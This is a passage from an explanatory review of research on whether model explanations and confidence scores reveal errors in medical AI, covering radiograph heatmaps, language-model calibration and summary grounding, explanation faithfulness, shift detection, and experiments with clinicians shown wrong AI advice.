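| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
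| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

The largest gain from adding heatmaps was 0.005, and the upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals were all below 0.011. The study was therefore large enough to rule out a useful improvement from this score.

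False positives had ordinary-looking heatmaps. For the convolutional network, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for both correct and wrong flags. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false positive comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence is in the chest, as it is when the finding is real. The convolutional network's map is a rearrangement of its score, but this can't account for the result, because enrichment depends on where the heat is and was almost uncorrelated with the margin among flagged findings.

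Grad-CAM, which produced these heatmaps, works poorly on transformers, so the researchers repeated the test with SHAP and LIME on up to 500 radiographs per hospital. LIME hides parts of an image at random and fits a simple model to the changes in the score. For the transformer, enrichment calculated with either method had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.54 at every hospital.

### How the relation reversed

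In Hanoi, adding heatmaps made the convolutional network's error detector worse. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often, so the regression gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Hanoi, correct flags tended to have concentrated maps, so the negative weight lowered the detector's estimates for flags that should have received higher ones.

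Keeping only the flags with the most concentrated heatmaps can therefore lower the share of false flags at one hospital and raise it at another. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were false. Keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps would have lowered that share to 50.3%, and keeping the half with the largest margins would have lowered it to 42.1%. At NIH, keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps would have raised the share from 63.6% to 64.8%.

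Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings at each hospital. At NIH, the median enrichment was 1.94 for enlarged hearts and 1.44 for infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung. If a hospital's enlarged-heart flags are mostly right and its infiltration flags mostly wrong, enrichment will tend to be higher for correct flags overall, even if it can't separate correct from incorrect flags within either finding. A hospital with a different mix of errors can show the opposite pattern. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, the median AUROC of the convolutional network's enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Enrichment beat chance in 3 of the 20 combinations of finding and hospital that had enough cases, while the margin beat chance in 14.

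Label errors may also have contributed. Some "false positives" at NIH are probably real findings that the search of the written reports missed, and their heatmaps would look like those of true positives. This could hide a weak signal at NIH, but it wouldn't explain the chance-level result at Stanford, where radiologists supplied the labels.

Local labels did not fix the method for flagged findings. When the researchers re-estimated the weights on Hanoi cases, enrichment received a positive weight, as expected, but the AUROC rose by only 0.009, with a confidence interval that included zero.

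### The exception for missed findings

When the convolutional network missed a real finding, its heatmap tended to be more concentrated on the chest than when it correctly reported nothing. Higher enrichment alone predicted missed findings with an AUROC of 0.65 at NIH, 0.70 at Stanford and 0.78 in Hanoi. Missed findings often have strong evidence in one place and a score just below the threshold.

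The margin alone mostly captures near misses, with an AUROC of 0.83 at NIH, 0.70 at Stanford and 0.84 in Hanoi. With weights from NIH, adding enrichment raised the AUROC by at most 0.008. When the researchers re-estimated the weights at Stanford, the gain rose to 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. In Hanoi, it was 0.024 for the convolutional network.

These gains are real, and a department that worries more about missed disease than false alarms might want them, but they require several hundred labeled local radiographs. Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital should first use those labels to set its thresholds. At Stanford, the transformer had missed every case of edema because its threshold came from NIH.

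Enrichment is also only one way to summarize a heatmap. Grad-CAM and LIME often disagreed about the same radiograph, and Chapagai and colleagues suggest that such disagreement might reveal errors where concentration does not. They did not test this or show the maps to radiologists, who might notice what a ratio of areas leaves out.

The results of two other 2026 studies, both of which Chapagai and colleagues cite, are consistent with this. Zain and colleagues compared heatmaps with radiologists' boxes on the Hanoi images and concluded that overlap is not evidence of a correct diagnosis. Ademola and Bodhani combined explanation quality with confidence to decide which radiographs to refer to a human, and reported marginal gains within a single dataset.

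### How strong the confidence baseline is

An AUROC between 0.61 and 0.69 is modest. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share that were false by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the hospital and the network, but many false flags remained. A more elaborate confidence score might do better.

Bernhardt et al. (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets. None consistently beat the simplest, which is the probability the network assigns to its top answer. The test images were similar to the training images, so the study left open whether the more elaborate scores would do better on images from a different hospital.

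Bungert and colleagues added such changes a year later, along with blurred, noisy and brightened images. On chest radiographs, the area under the risk–coverage curve for the top probability was 15.3% without a shift (lower is better), 18.6% on corrupted images and 23.1% at a new site. The strongest alternative, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the answers, scored 14.9%, 17.9% and 22.1% on the same tests. However, it did slightly worse than the top probability on corrupted microscope images. Another score was the best on skin images from a cancer center in New York but fell behind others on those from a hospital in Barcelona. A hospital choosing a score from published results could easily pick one that fails on its own images.

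Chapagai and colleagues report that a larger evaluation by Steinmetz, Frouin and colleagues (2026), which used realistic shifts in biomedical images, again found no score that consistently outperformed simple baselines. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) summarizes the wider literature on image classifiers similarly.

Newer evidence from outside medicine supports the other side. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) built a score from a network's activations that matched or beat the top probability in 382 of 385 tests on shifted photographs. The gains were largest where the top probability worked worst, so it would be interesting to try the score on medical images.

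Recalibration can also reduce a model's average calibration error while increasing the error in some groups of predictions. *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability* (Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea, 2026) examines a model that identifies the underlying cause of death from the codes on US death certificates with 99% accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced its average calibration error from 1.40% to 1.13%, but the largest error in any one group of predictions rose from 30.9% to 42.2%. When a model is very confident and nearly always right, few of its predictions fall in the uncertain groups, so these groups hardly affect the average, even though they are the ones a reviewer would look at.

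### A second model's reasons

The most favorable result for explanations comes from a language model. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The model gave a yes-or-no answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the five record entries it named as most important. The researchers also trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on 8,000 admissions from the same database and used SHAP to find its five most important entries for each patient.

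They then compared the two lists. Their disagreement score is

$$\mathrm{ADS}=1-\tau$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. The score therefore runs from 0 for full agreement to 2 for complete reversal. The idea is that the language model is more likely to be wrong about a patient when its reasons differ from those of a better model.

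With four worked examples in the prompt, the language model was right for 68.3% of patients, but its stated confidence was about 0.94 for nearly all of them. This gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.254 and an error-detection AUROC of 0.53. Dasula and colleagues trained another model, the calibrator, to predict whether the language model was right. The calibrator reduced the ECE to 0.080 and raised the AUROC to 0.71.

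The AUROC of 0.71 matters more for error detection than the drop in ECE, because giving every prediction the same confidence of 0.683 would bring ECE close to zero. A simpler calibrator in the same study, a logistic regression, reached an ECE of 0.043 but an AUROC of only 0.55.

That figure can't be credited to the explanations, because the calibrator also received XGBoost's confidence, the language model's confidence and the difference between them. Dasula and colleagues did not report results without either the confidence inputs or the comparison of reasons. XGBoost's confidence carries some information by itself. The language model was right for 54% of patients when XGBoost's confidence was low, 74% when it was medium and 65% when it was high. Ranking patients by these three bands alone gives an AUROC of about 0.58. A calibrator built from decision trees could easily use a pattern that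 rises and then falls, but a logistic regression would have difficulty fitting it.

A much simpler signal does at least as well as the full calibrator. The percentages in the study imply these counts for the 300 patients:

| | XGBoost right | XGBoost wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Language model right | 196 | 9 |
| Language model wrong | 51 | 44 |

Since there are only two possible answers, the models agree when both are right or both are wrong. The language model was correct for 82% of the 240 patients on whom the models agreed, but only 15% of the 60 on whom they disagreed. Trusting the language model only when the two answers match gives an error-detection AUROC of about 0.75, without using any explanations.

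The difference between 0.75 and 0.71 could easily be chance, because with 205 right answers and 95 wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.77. The results can also be explained without any contribution from the reasons. A hospital that runs XGBoost could use its answers instead, which were right for 82.3% of the patients.

The study is more persuasive about the weakness of a language model's stated reasons. In one condition, the researchers gave the model no worked examples but put XGBoost's five most important entries in the prompt. The model's own list then resembled XGBoost's, and the two agreed almost perfectly on whether each shared entry raised or lowered the risk, but the model's accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%. A doctor who found those reasons sensible would therefore have learned very little about whether the answer was right.

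### Checking a summary against its source

Explanations may work better when the input contains the evidence needed to judge the output. For instance, when a language model summarizes a consultation, a sentence in the summary is wrong if the transcript doesn't support it. The patient's later outcomes, some of which no record could have predicted, don't affect that judgment.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, look for unsupported sentences using attention weights. These are numbers inside a language model that set how much each earlier word contributes to the processing of the current one. For each word $t$ of the summary, the method averages the weights across the whole network and adds them up within each source sentence $S$. It keeps the largest total:

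$$c_t=\max_S\sum_{i\in S}\bar a_t(i)$$

where $\bar a_t(i)$ is the average weight on source word $i$. Combining $c_t$ over the words of a summary sentence, for example by averaging, gives a groundedness score. A low score means that the model's attention was scattered and no source sentence stood out. The same totals also yield citations, which let a clinician jump to the passage that a sentence seems to come from.

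The researchers tested two models on 1,662 online consultations and 1,603 radiology reports. About 38% of each model's sentences lacked full support in the source. For HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model with extra medical training, groundedness separated supported from unsupported sentences with an AUROC of 0.767. Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of sentences raised the share of supported ones from 61.7% to 72.6%. For Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, the AUROC was only 0.586, even with the highest word score in each sentence used as the sentence's score. The averaging that worked best for the medical model gave 0.518.

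Yan and colleagues attribute the gap to medical training. But they compared only one model of each kind, so other differences between the two models could explain it equally well.

Their comparison method used a small, separate language model to measure how similar each summary sentence was to the closest source sentence. It scored 0.764 for the medical model and 0.697 for the general one, so attention was no better in one case and clearly worse in the other. However, attention needs no second model. The study did not compare groundedness with the summarizing model's output confidence, the equivalent of the margin in the radiograph study. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged which sentences were supported, and the researchers checked 100 of its judgments by hand.

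### Are the explanations stable and faithful?

Explanations might fail to reveal errors because they describe the model poorly. An explanation is faithful if the inputs it marks as important drive the prediction. It is stable if it stays roughly the same after small changes that shouldn't matter, such as retraining the same network from different random starting values.

In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) tested the stability of attention weights, which developers often present as an explanation. They trained 1,000 copies of an attention-based network that predicts death and severity of illness from patients' measurements over time. For the same patient, different copies gave high weights to different measurements at different times.

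This would undermine a warning rule based on attention weights. A hospital might find that predictions are often wrong when the weights are high for old laboratory results, but that pattern could disappear as soon as the vendor retrains the model. A change in the weights doesn't prove that they misdescribe either copy of the model, since the two copies may have learned to use different measurements.

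To compare the faithfulness of six explanation methods, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, used records from MIMIC-IV, the same Boston database that Dasula and colleagues used. They trained three kinds of network to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each explanation, they removed the inputs that it ranked as important and recorded the drop in the predicted probability, called comprehensiveness. They then did the same with the inputs that it ranked as unimportant, calling that drop sufficiency. A method's overall score was

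$$\text{comprehensiveness}\times(1-\text{sufficiency})$$

Suppose a network predicts 0.80. Removing the inputs marked important lowers this to 0.30, and removing those marked unimportant lowers it to 0.75. The drops are 0.50 and 0.05, so the score is 0.50 × (1 − 0.05), or about 0.48. An explanation that picked inputs at random would usually score lower, because its two drops would be similar.

Two established methods, LIME and DeepLIFT (which traces changes in activations back through the network), each did worse than random picking in three of the nine combinations of network and task. GIM, a newer method designed for language models, did worse in two. SHAP did better than random picking in all nine, but explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would have taken an estimated 300 hours. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input as the inputs move from a blank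 record to the patient's actual values, also did better than random picking in all nine and was more faithful than SHAP in seven of nine comparisons.

The most faithful method overall weights attention by how strongly the output responds to it. Yadav and Subbian studied the attention scores themselves, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. The studies also tested different properties, as an explanation can describe one network well even if a retrained network would have a different explanation.

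More faithful explanations would not necessarily be good at detecting errors. In the radiograph study, Chapagai and colleagues replaced the final layer of each network with random numbers, and the heatmaps changed almost completely. This showed that the heatmaps depended on what the networks had learned, but they still did little to identify the false flags.

### Detecting a shift and detecting an error

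Explanations may be more useful for monitoring a model across a whole hospital. If the model starts relying on different inputs after a change of scanner or patient population, its explanations will change on average, even before anyone knows the outcomes. Researchers call this explanation shift. Chapagai and colleagues cite work by Mougan and colleagues that uses it to detect distribution shift.

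In the reported results, the convolutional network's heatmaps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at NIH for five of the six findings with enough cases. The pooled average hardly changed because the two hospitals had different mixes of findings, so a monitor that ignored the type of finding would have missed the difference. The transformer's heatmaps were more concentrated on the chest at Stanford overall.

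Despite both changes, a larger share of flags was correct at Stanford than at NIH (53% versus 36% for the convolutional network and 51% versus 34% for the transformer), perhaps because the findings were more common among the Stanford patients. Explanations can also stay the same while a model gets worse. Chapagai and colleagues cite a study by Mamun and colleagues in which the share of attribution inside the lungs changed little at an outside hospital while calibration worsened.

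A shift that is clear across a group of patients may not be detectable in any one of them. Suppose enrichment averages 1.60 at the home hospital, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and 1.50 at a new one. Chance moves an average over 500 radiographs by only about 0.01, so the drop is unmistakable. But a single heatmap with an enrichment of 1.50 would be ordinary at either hospital.

Studies of shift detection therefore work with batches. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* used retinal photographs to simulate changes in image quality and in patients' sex, ethnicity and other illnesses. The best method, applied to batches of 10 to 500 images, trained a second model to tell old images from new ones. An alarm from such a test is a good reason to collect labels at the new site, but it doesn't identify the patients whose diagnoses are wrong.

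Other methods compare one image at a time with the training data. Even these are poor at finding errors, because an image's familiarity doesn't determine how hard it is to diagnose. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks on breast ultrasound scans without written annotations and then tested them on scans that had annotations. One score measured how far a scan's activations lay from those of the training scans. With one of the two networks, this score distinguished annotated from clean scans with an AUROC of 0.77, but its AUROC for detecting errors was only 0.53. The same network's top probability was worse at detecting annotations (0.56) but better at detecting errors (0.66).

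The top probability failed to flag the annotations partly because unfamiliar marks can make a network more confident. In a parallel experiment with skin images, Anthony and Kamnitsas digitally erased rulers and found some diagnoses that were correct only when the ruler was there. An error-detection score counts these as successes, although the network might fail on the same patient without a ruler. When the researchers discarded unfamiliar images and then low-confidence predictions, the remaining diagnoses were more accurate and depended less on the rulers and annotations, but a human had more images to read.

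## Experiments with clinicians shown explanations or confidence

Researchers test whether explanations or confidence scores help clinicians catch more AI errors by giving them cases with known answers, including some the AI gets wrong, and varying what appears next to the AI's prediction. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion over one's own judgment or other evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found reports of automation bias or similar over-reliance in 10 of 57 studies.

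Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether explanations help clinicians catch an AI's errors. If explanations lead people to follow the AI more often, and the AI is usually right, their accuracy will rise even if they catch fewer of its errors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.013). This result favors explanations, but the gain could have come from accepting more correct predictions, rejecting more wrong ones, or both. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so it could not show whether explanations help people catch mistakes.

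Even the overall gain is uncertain. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The added gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

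### Reasons that should have given the error away

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomized experiment in JAMA with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI and six with ratings from an AI model, and about half of the participants also saw heatmaps. For three of the six patients, the ratings came from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

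The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another model that predicted heart failure in overweight patients, with heatmaps that highlighted body fat. Because the highlighted features were plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis, explanations should expose these errors if they expose any.

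Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each made five choices alone and twelve with a recommendation, and four of the twelve recommendations were wrong. No model produced the recommendations; for the wrong ones, the researchers chose a drug that a panel of five experts had rated a poor choice for that patient, such as venlafaxine for someone with hypertensive heart disease. Some recommendations came with four items from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. Clinicians scored 1 for choosing one of the best drugs, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

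In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025), 31 medical geneticists judged from photographs whether each of 18 children had one of five genetic syndromes or none. They answered first on their own and again after seeing a neural network's probability for each option. Thirteen of them also saw heatmaps and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had mattered to the network's prediction. The network was wrong on six of the 18 photographs. These were real errors, but the researchers had chosen the photographs to include that number.

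The table shows the change in clinicians' accuracy from their unaided level, in percentage points. For Jacobs and colleagues, it shows the change in points on their scale, multiplied by 100. For Jabbour and colleagues, "correct" means the unbiased model, which was reasonably accurate but not perfect.

| Experiment | Correct advice, no explanation | Correct advice, explanation | Wrong advice, no explanation | Wrong advice, explanation |
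|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | +2.9 | +4.4 | −11.3 | −9.1 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | +3.7 | +4.0 | −5.9 | −9.5 |
| Sümer and colleagues | +19.0 | +14.6 | −21.3 | −20.5 |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy in all three experiments, and explanations did not clearly change the size of the drop. In Jabbour's experiment, participants who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better with the biased models than those who did not (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have had no effect, and at best they restored about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. Jabbour thinks the problem is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A doctor who sees color over the spine could easily mistake it for a quirk of the software.

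The antidepressant result does not prove that explanations make wrong advice more harmful, although it is often presented that way. When wrong advice came with the patient's history as an explanation, clinicians' average score was 0.262, significantly below the 0.357 they achieved with no advice. But wrong advice without an explanation already lowered the score to 0.298, and the confidence intervals for 0.262 and 0.298 overlap heavily. The experiment does make a large benefit from this kind of explanation unlikely.

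Jacobs and colleagues also tried a placebo, which was only a statement that the recommendation came from the patient's diagnosis codes. In another condition, they showed clinicians prescribing rules written by experts, such as favoring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. The scores after wrong advice were 0.311 with the placebo and 0.327 with the rules. The rules may have helped because they contained information about the drugs, whereas the list of history items described only the supposed model. However, these differences could also be due to chance.

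Sümer and colleagues found a more encouraging sign in the geneticists' confidence ratings, which used a five-point scale. When the network was wrong, confidence fell by 0.154 points among geneticists who saw heatmaps and by 0.056 among those who saw only probabilities. When it was right, confidence rose by 0.409 and 0.296 points, respectively. Both differences favor heatmaps, but the groups were small and the uncertainty is large. The geneticists had to pick a diagnosis in the experiment, but in a clinic a doubtful geneticist could ask for more information or order a test, so a loss of confidence might be enough to catch an error.

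The geneticists rated the heatmaps poorly, with more than a third giving them the lowest possible rating for usefulness. On average, they gave the probabilities mildly positive ratings.

### Written reasons and the order of advice

Written explanations take less effort to interpret than heatmaps. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, with heatmaps, similar images, and a plain display of the prediction and its confidence. A separate network made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V had to justify them even when they were wrong. The study was published in Nature Medicine on August 4, 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI.

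In one experiment, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each saw ten correct AI predictions and two wrong ones. Without written explanations, their accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong. With written explanations, it rose by 13.4 and fell by 21.1, so the explanations made people follow the AI more in both cases. The explanations rarely mentioned features that were absent, but they overstated ambiguous ones. In one example, the text described a harmless mole as asymmetrical, in line with the network's wrong diagnosis of melanoma.

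The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, and they found that medical students doing the same task deferred to the AI more. The physicians may indeed be resilient to wrong predictions, but this task was a poor test of that. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so even complete deference to wrong predictions could have lowered their accuracy by only about 11.5 points.

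Half the participants saw the AI's suggestion before giving their own answer, and half saw it afterwards. Among physicians who received written reasons, seeing the suggestion first raised the share who were "deferential" by 19.0 percentage points, the largest increase for any display. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, which seems sensible and takes little extra effort.

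Still, the evidence for it is weak. Physicians counted as deferential if they got no right answers on the photographs that the AI got wrong, and each physician saw only two or three of those on average. At 11.5% accuracy, a physician who ignored the AI would miss all of them about three times in four and so count as deferential. Each combination of display and order had only about 19 physicians, so 19 percentage points is about four people. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy.

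Written reasons improved physicians' sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.494 with written reasons and 0.084 without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). Xu and colleagues report that this benefit persisted when the AI was wrong, whereas the other kinds of explanation weakened the match between confidence and accuracy. Written reasons raised accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the plain display, though this difference could be due to chance. As with the geneticists, explanations seem to have affected the physicians' confidence more than their answers.

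However, clinicians' confidence does not always become better matched to accuracy. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a decision-support system made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not follow the system's accuracy.

### Good advice with bad reasons

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, reversed the usual experiment by corrupting the explanation and leaving the advice unchanged. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first alone, then with a dose from the model, then with the dose and a list of reasons. The reasons came from a method related to SHAP that also scores pairs of record entries, such as blood glucose together with an earlier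 insulin dose. Measured against doses chosen by three specialists, the clinicians' average error was 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the model's dose and 0.89 with the reasons added, though the last improvement was not significant. Their confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then 8.49 out of 10.

In another test with ten cases, He and colleagues shuffled the reasons without telling the clinicians, so that each entry appeared with another entry's contribution. The benefit of the AI shrank or reversed, especially for junior doctors. The measure of benefit combines dose accuracy with the doctor's confidence in the dose, so part of the loss may be lower confidence rather than worse doses.

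The result suggests that clinicians read explanations and respond to their content. But the model's recommended dose was as good as before, so clinicians should have accepted it despite the nonsensical explanation. Doubting advice because its explanation looks wrong catches errors only if bad explanations tend to accompany bad advice. In the radiograph study by Chapagai and colleagues, the heatmaps for false flags looked much like those for correct ones.

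### People who ignore the AI

A clinician who ignores every AI prediction will never be misled by a wrong one, so resistance to bad advice is a misleading measure on its own. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, also measured how often they rejected good advice. The dermatologists kept their first answer in 487 of the 569 cases (85.6%) where they were right and the AI was wrong, but adopted the AI's answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10.0%) where they were wrong and the AI was right.

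Jacobs and colleagues found a similar result. Their simulated system would have scored 0.667 on its own, but correct recommendations raised the clinicians' score only from 0.357 to 0.384. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) counted both kinds of mistake for each judgment. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, a task they normally do by taking measurements. They worked through 65 images alone, 65 with a model's estimates and 65 with explanations that compared parts of the scan with parts of the model's training scans. The average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 with estimates and 14.3 with explanations. The further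 drop with explanations was not significant (p = 0.6), and everyone completed the three stages in the same order, so practice could have contributed to it.

Nicolson and colleagues did not plant errors. They called reliance appropriate when a clinician moved toward the model's estimate and it was more accurate than the clinician's own, or did not rely on it when it was less accurate. The share of appropriate decisions was 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, which again was not a significant difference. With explanations, clinicians wrongly ignored the model about twice as often as they wrongly relied on it. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

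Individual clinicians reacted very differently to the explanations, which the averages don't show. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when explanations appeared, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but Nicolson and colleagues couldn't predict who they would be from age, experience or earlier opinions of AI. A hospital therefore can't easily offer explanations only to the staff who will benefit.

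### Showing the model's confidence

Some AI errors that mislead clinicians occur when the AI's output is uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors looking for abnormal tissue in Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. When examiners switched to a wrong assessment because of the AI, they tended to be less confident, and the AI's assessment was often unstable. Displaying the AI's uncertainty might have prevented some of these switches, but the study did not test this.

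Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested a confidence display on 192 people recruited online, who were not clinicians. Participants saw results from imaginary health apps that used photographs of skin, recordings of breathing or motion data, with and without a confidence score from 0 to 100. They trusted results with high scores more and were more willing to make a medical decision based on them, while low scores made them less willing. The effect on trust was moderate ($r = 0.39$) and the effect on decisions was small ($r = 0.18$).

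Participants only stated what they intended to do about invented results, and the experiment did not measure whether they made better decisions. The score also measured how closely the input resembled the model's training data, not the chance that a result was right. The researchers scaled it so that about 95% of familiar inputs would score 90 or more. The skin model was wrong on 8% of familiar images, so even if every familiar image scoring below 90 had been an error, over a third of these errors would still have scored at least 90.

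The score works best on obviously unsuitable inputs. The skin model diagnosed every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion, and the two better detectors flagged at least 95% of those photographs as unfamiliar. On skin images from another collection, the model's accuracy dropped from 92% to 74%, but the same two detectors flagged only 10% and 26% of the images. Users who trust high scores would be worse off with most of the images that were not flagged.

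In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They saw ten images without AI assistance, ten with a suggested diagnosis, ten with a probability for each diagnosis, and then two more sets with the suspected tumor marked. Low confidence scores made the clinicians trust the suggestions less, agree with them less and take longer to reach a diagnosis. High scores increased their trust but also led to over-reliance, which lowered diagnostic accuracy.

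This roughly matches the hoped-for effect of a low score and the feared effect of a high one. But the order of the sets was fixed, so the study can't cleanly separate the effect of adding probabilities from practice or fatigue.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) directly examined wrong predictions made with high confidence. Five medical experts classified images of blood cells with the help of a model and its uncertainty score. Some of the model's errors had high uncertainty scores and others had low ones. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses (40%). The study had no comparison group that saw no scores, so we can't tell whether the scores raised or lowered that rate.

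The researchers then added explanations of why the model was uncertain. The experts became more confident when the model was right and less confident when it was wrong and uncertain. The reported improvement does not extend to silent failures, which are wrong predictions with low uncertainty, where there is little uncertainty to explain.

If people trust high confidence scores and doubt low ones, showing the scores can help only as much as they distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. A display that works well at one hospital may therefore lead staff to trust many more errors at another, if the scores distinguish errors less well there.

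None of these experiments properly compares confidence with explanations. Xu and colleagues come closest, because their plain display included the model's confidence, but they had no group that saw a prediction without it. All the geneticists saw probabilities too, including one of 89.5% for a wrong diagnosis. A fair comparison would randomly assign clinicians to see a prediction alone, with confidence, with an explanation, or with both, and would report results for wrong predictions separately.

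### Chosen errors and missing patients

The experimenters decide how often the AI is wrong, and that can determine which display looks better. Among the lay participants, written reasons beat the plain display by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lost to it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If the AI is wrong on a fraction $p$ of cases, the overall advantage of written reasons is

$$4.8\,(1-p)-6.5\,p$$

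At the experiment's error rate of one in six, this comes to about +2.9 points. It falls to zero when the AI is wrong 42% of the time and to about −0.9 at 50%, a realistic rate for some hospital alerts. The same explanations would therefore look helpful in one study and harmful in another, even if people reacted to them the same way.

The formula assumes that people behave the same way at every error rate, and they may not. A nurse who has seen fifty false alerts from a system will probably respond to the next alert differently from one who has seen fifty correct alerts. Jacobs and colleagues prevented such learning by telling clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model. This was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of single errors, but ward staff use the same model repeatedly and may learn where it fails.

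Most of the experiments also replace the patient with a description or an image. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a study of how physicians learn from evidence that contradicts an AI, acknowledges that real clinicians usually know a patient's history, other illnesses and course of disease. The physicians in Xu's experiment had only a photograph, without even the patient's age. Removing this information may make explanations look less useful than they are, because a clinician needs something to check them against. But the experiments may also make explanations look more useful than they are, because participants have no other patients waiting and aren't responsible for the outcome, while a busy doctor may not open the explanation at all.

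The small samples matter most for the null results. Thirteen geneticists who each saw six wrong predictions gave at most 78 answers about them, and five experts or eight clinicians can't represent a profession. A nonsignificant result in studies this small doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

### How an uninformative signal could help

An explanation that fails to predict errors on its own could still help someone who has information the model lacks. Suppose a sepsis model raises 200 alerts, and the explanation for each gives either white-cell count or temperature as the main reason. Every patient has either leukemia, which can raise the white-cell count, or a recent blood transfusion, which can cause a fever. The nurse knows which, but the model's inputs include neither.

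| Main reason given | Wrong alerts, patients with leukemia | Wrong alerts, patients with a transfusion |
|---|---|---|
| White-cell count | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Temperature | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

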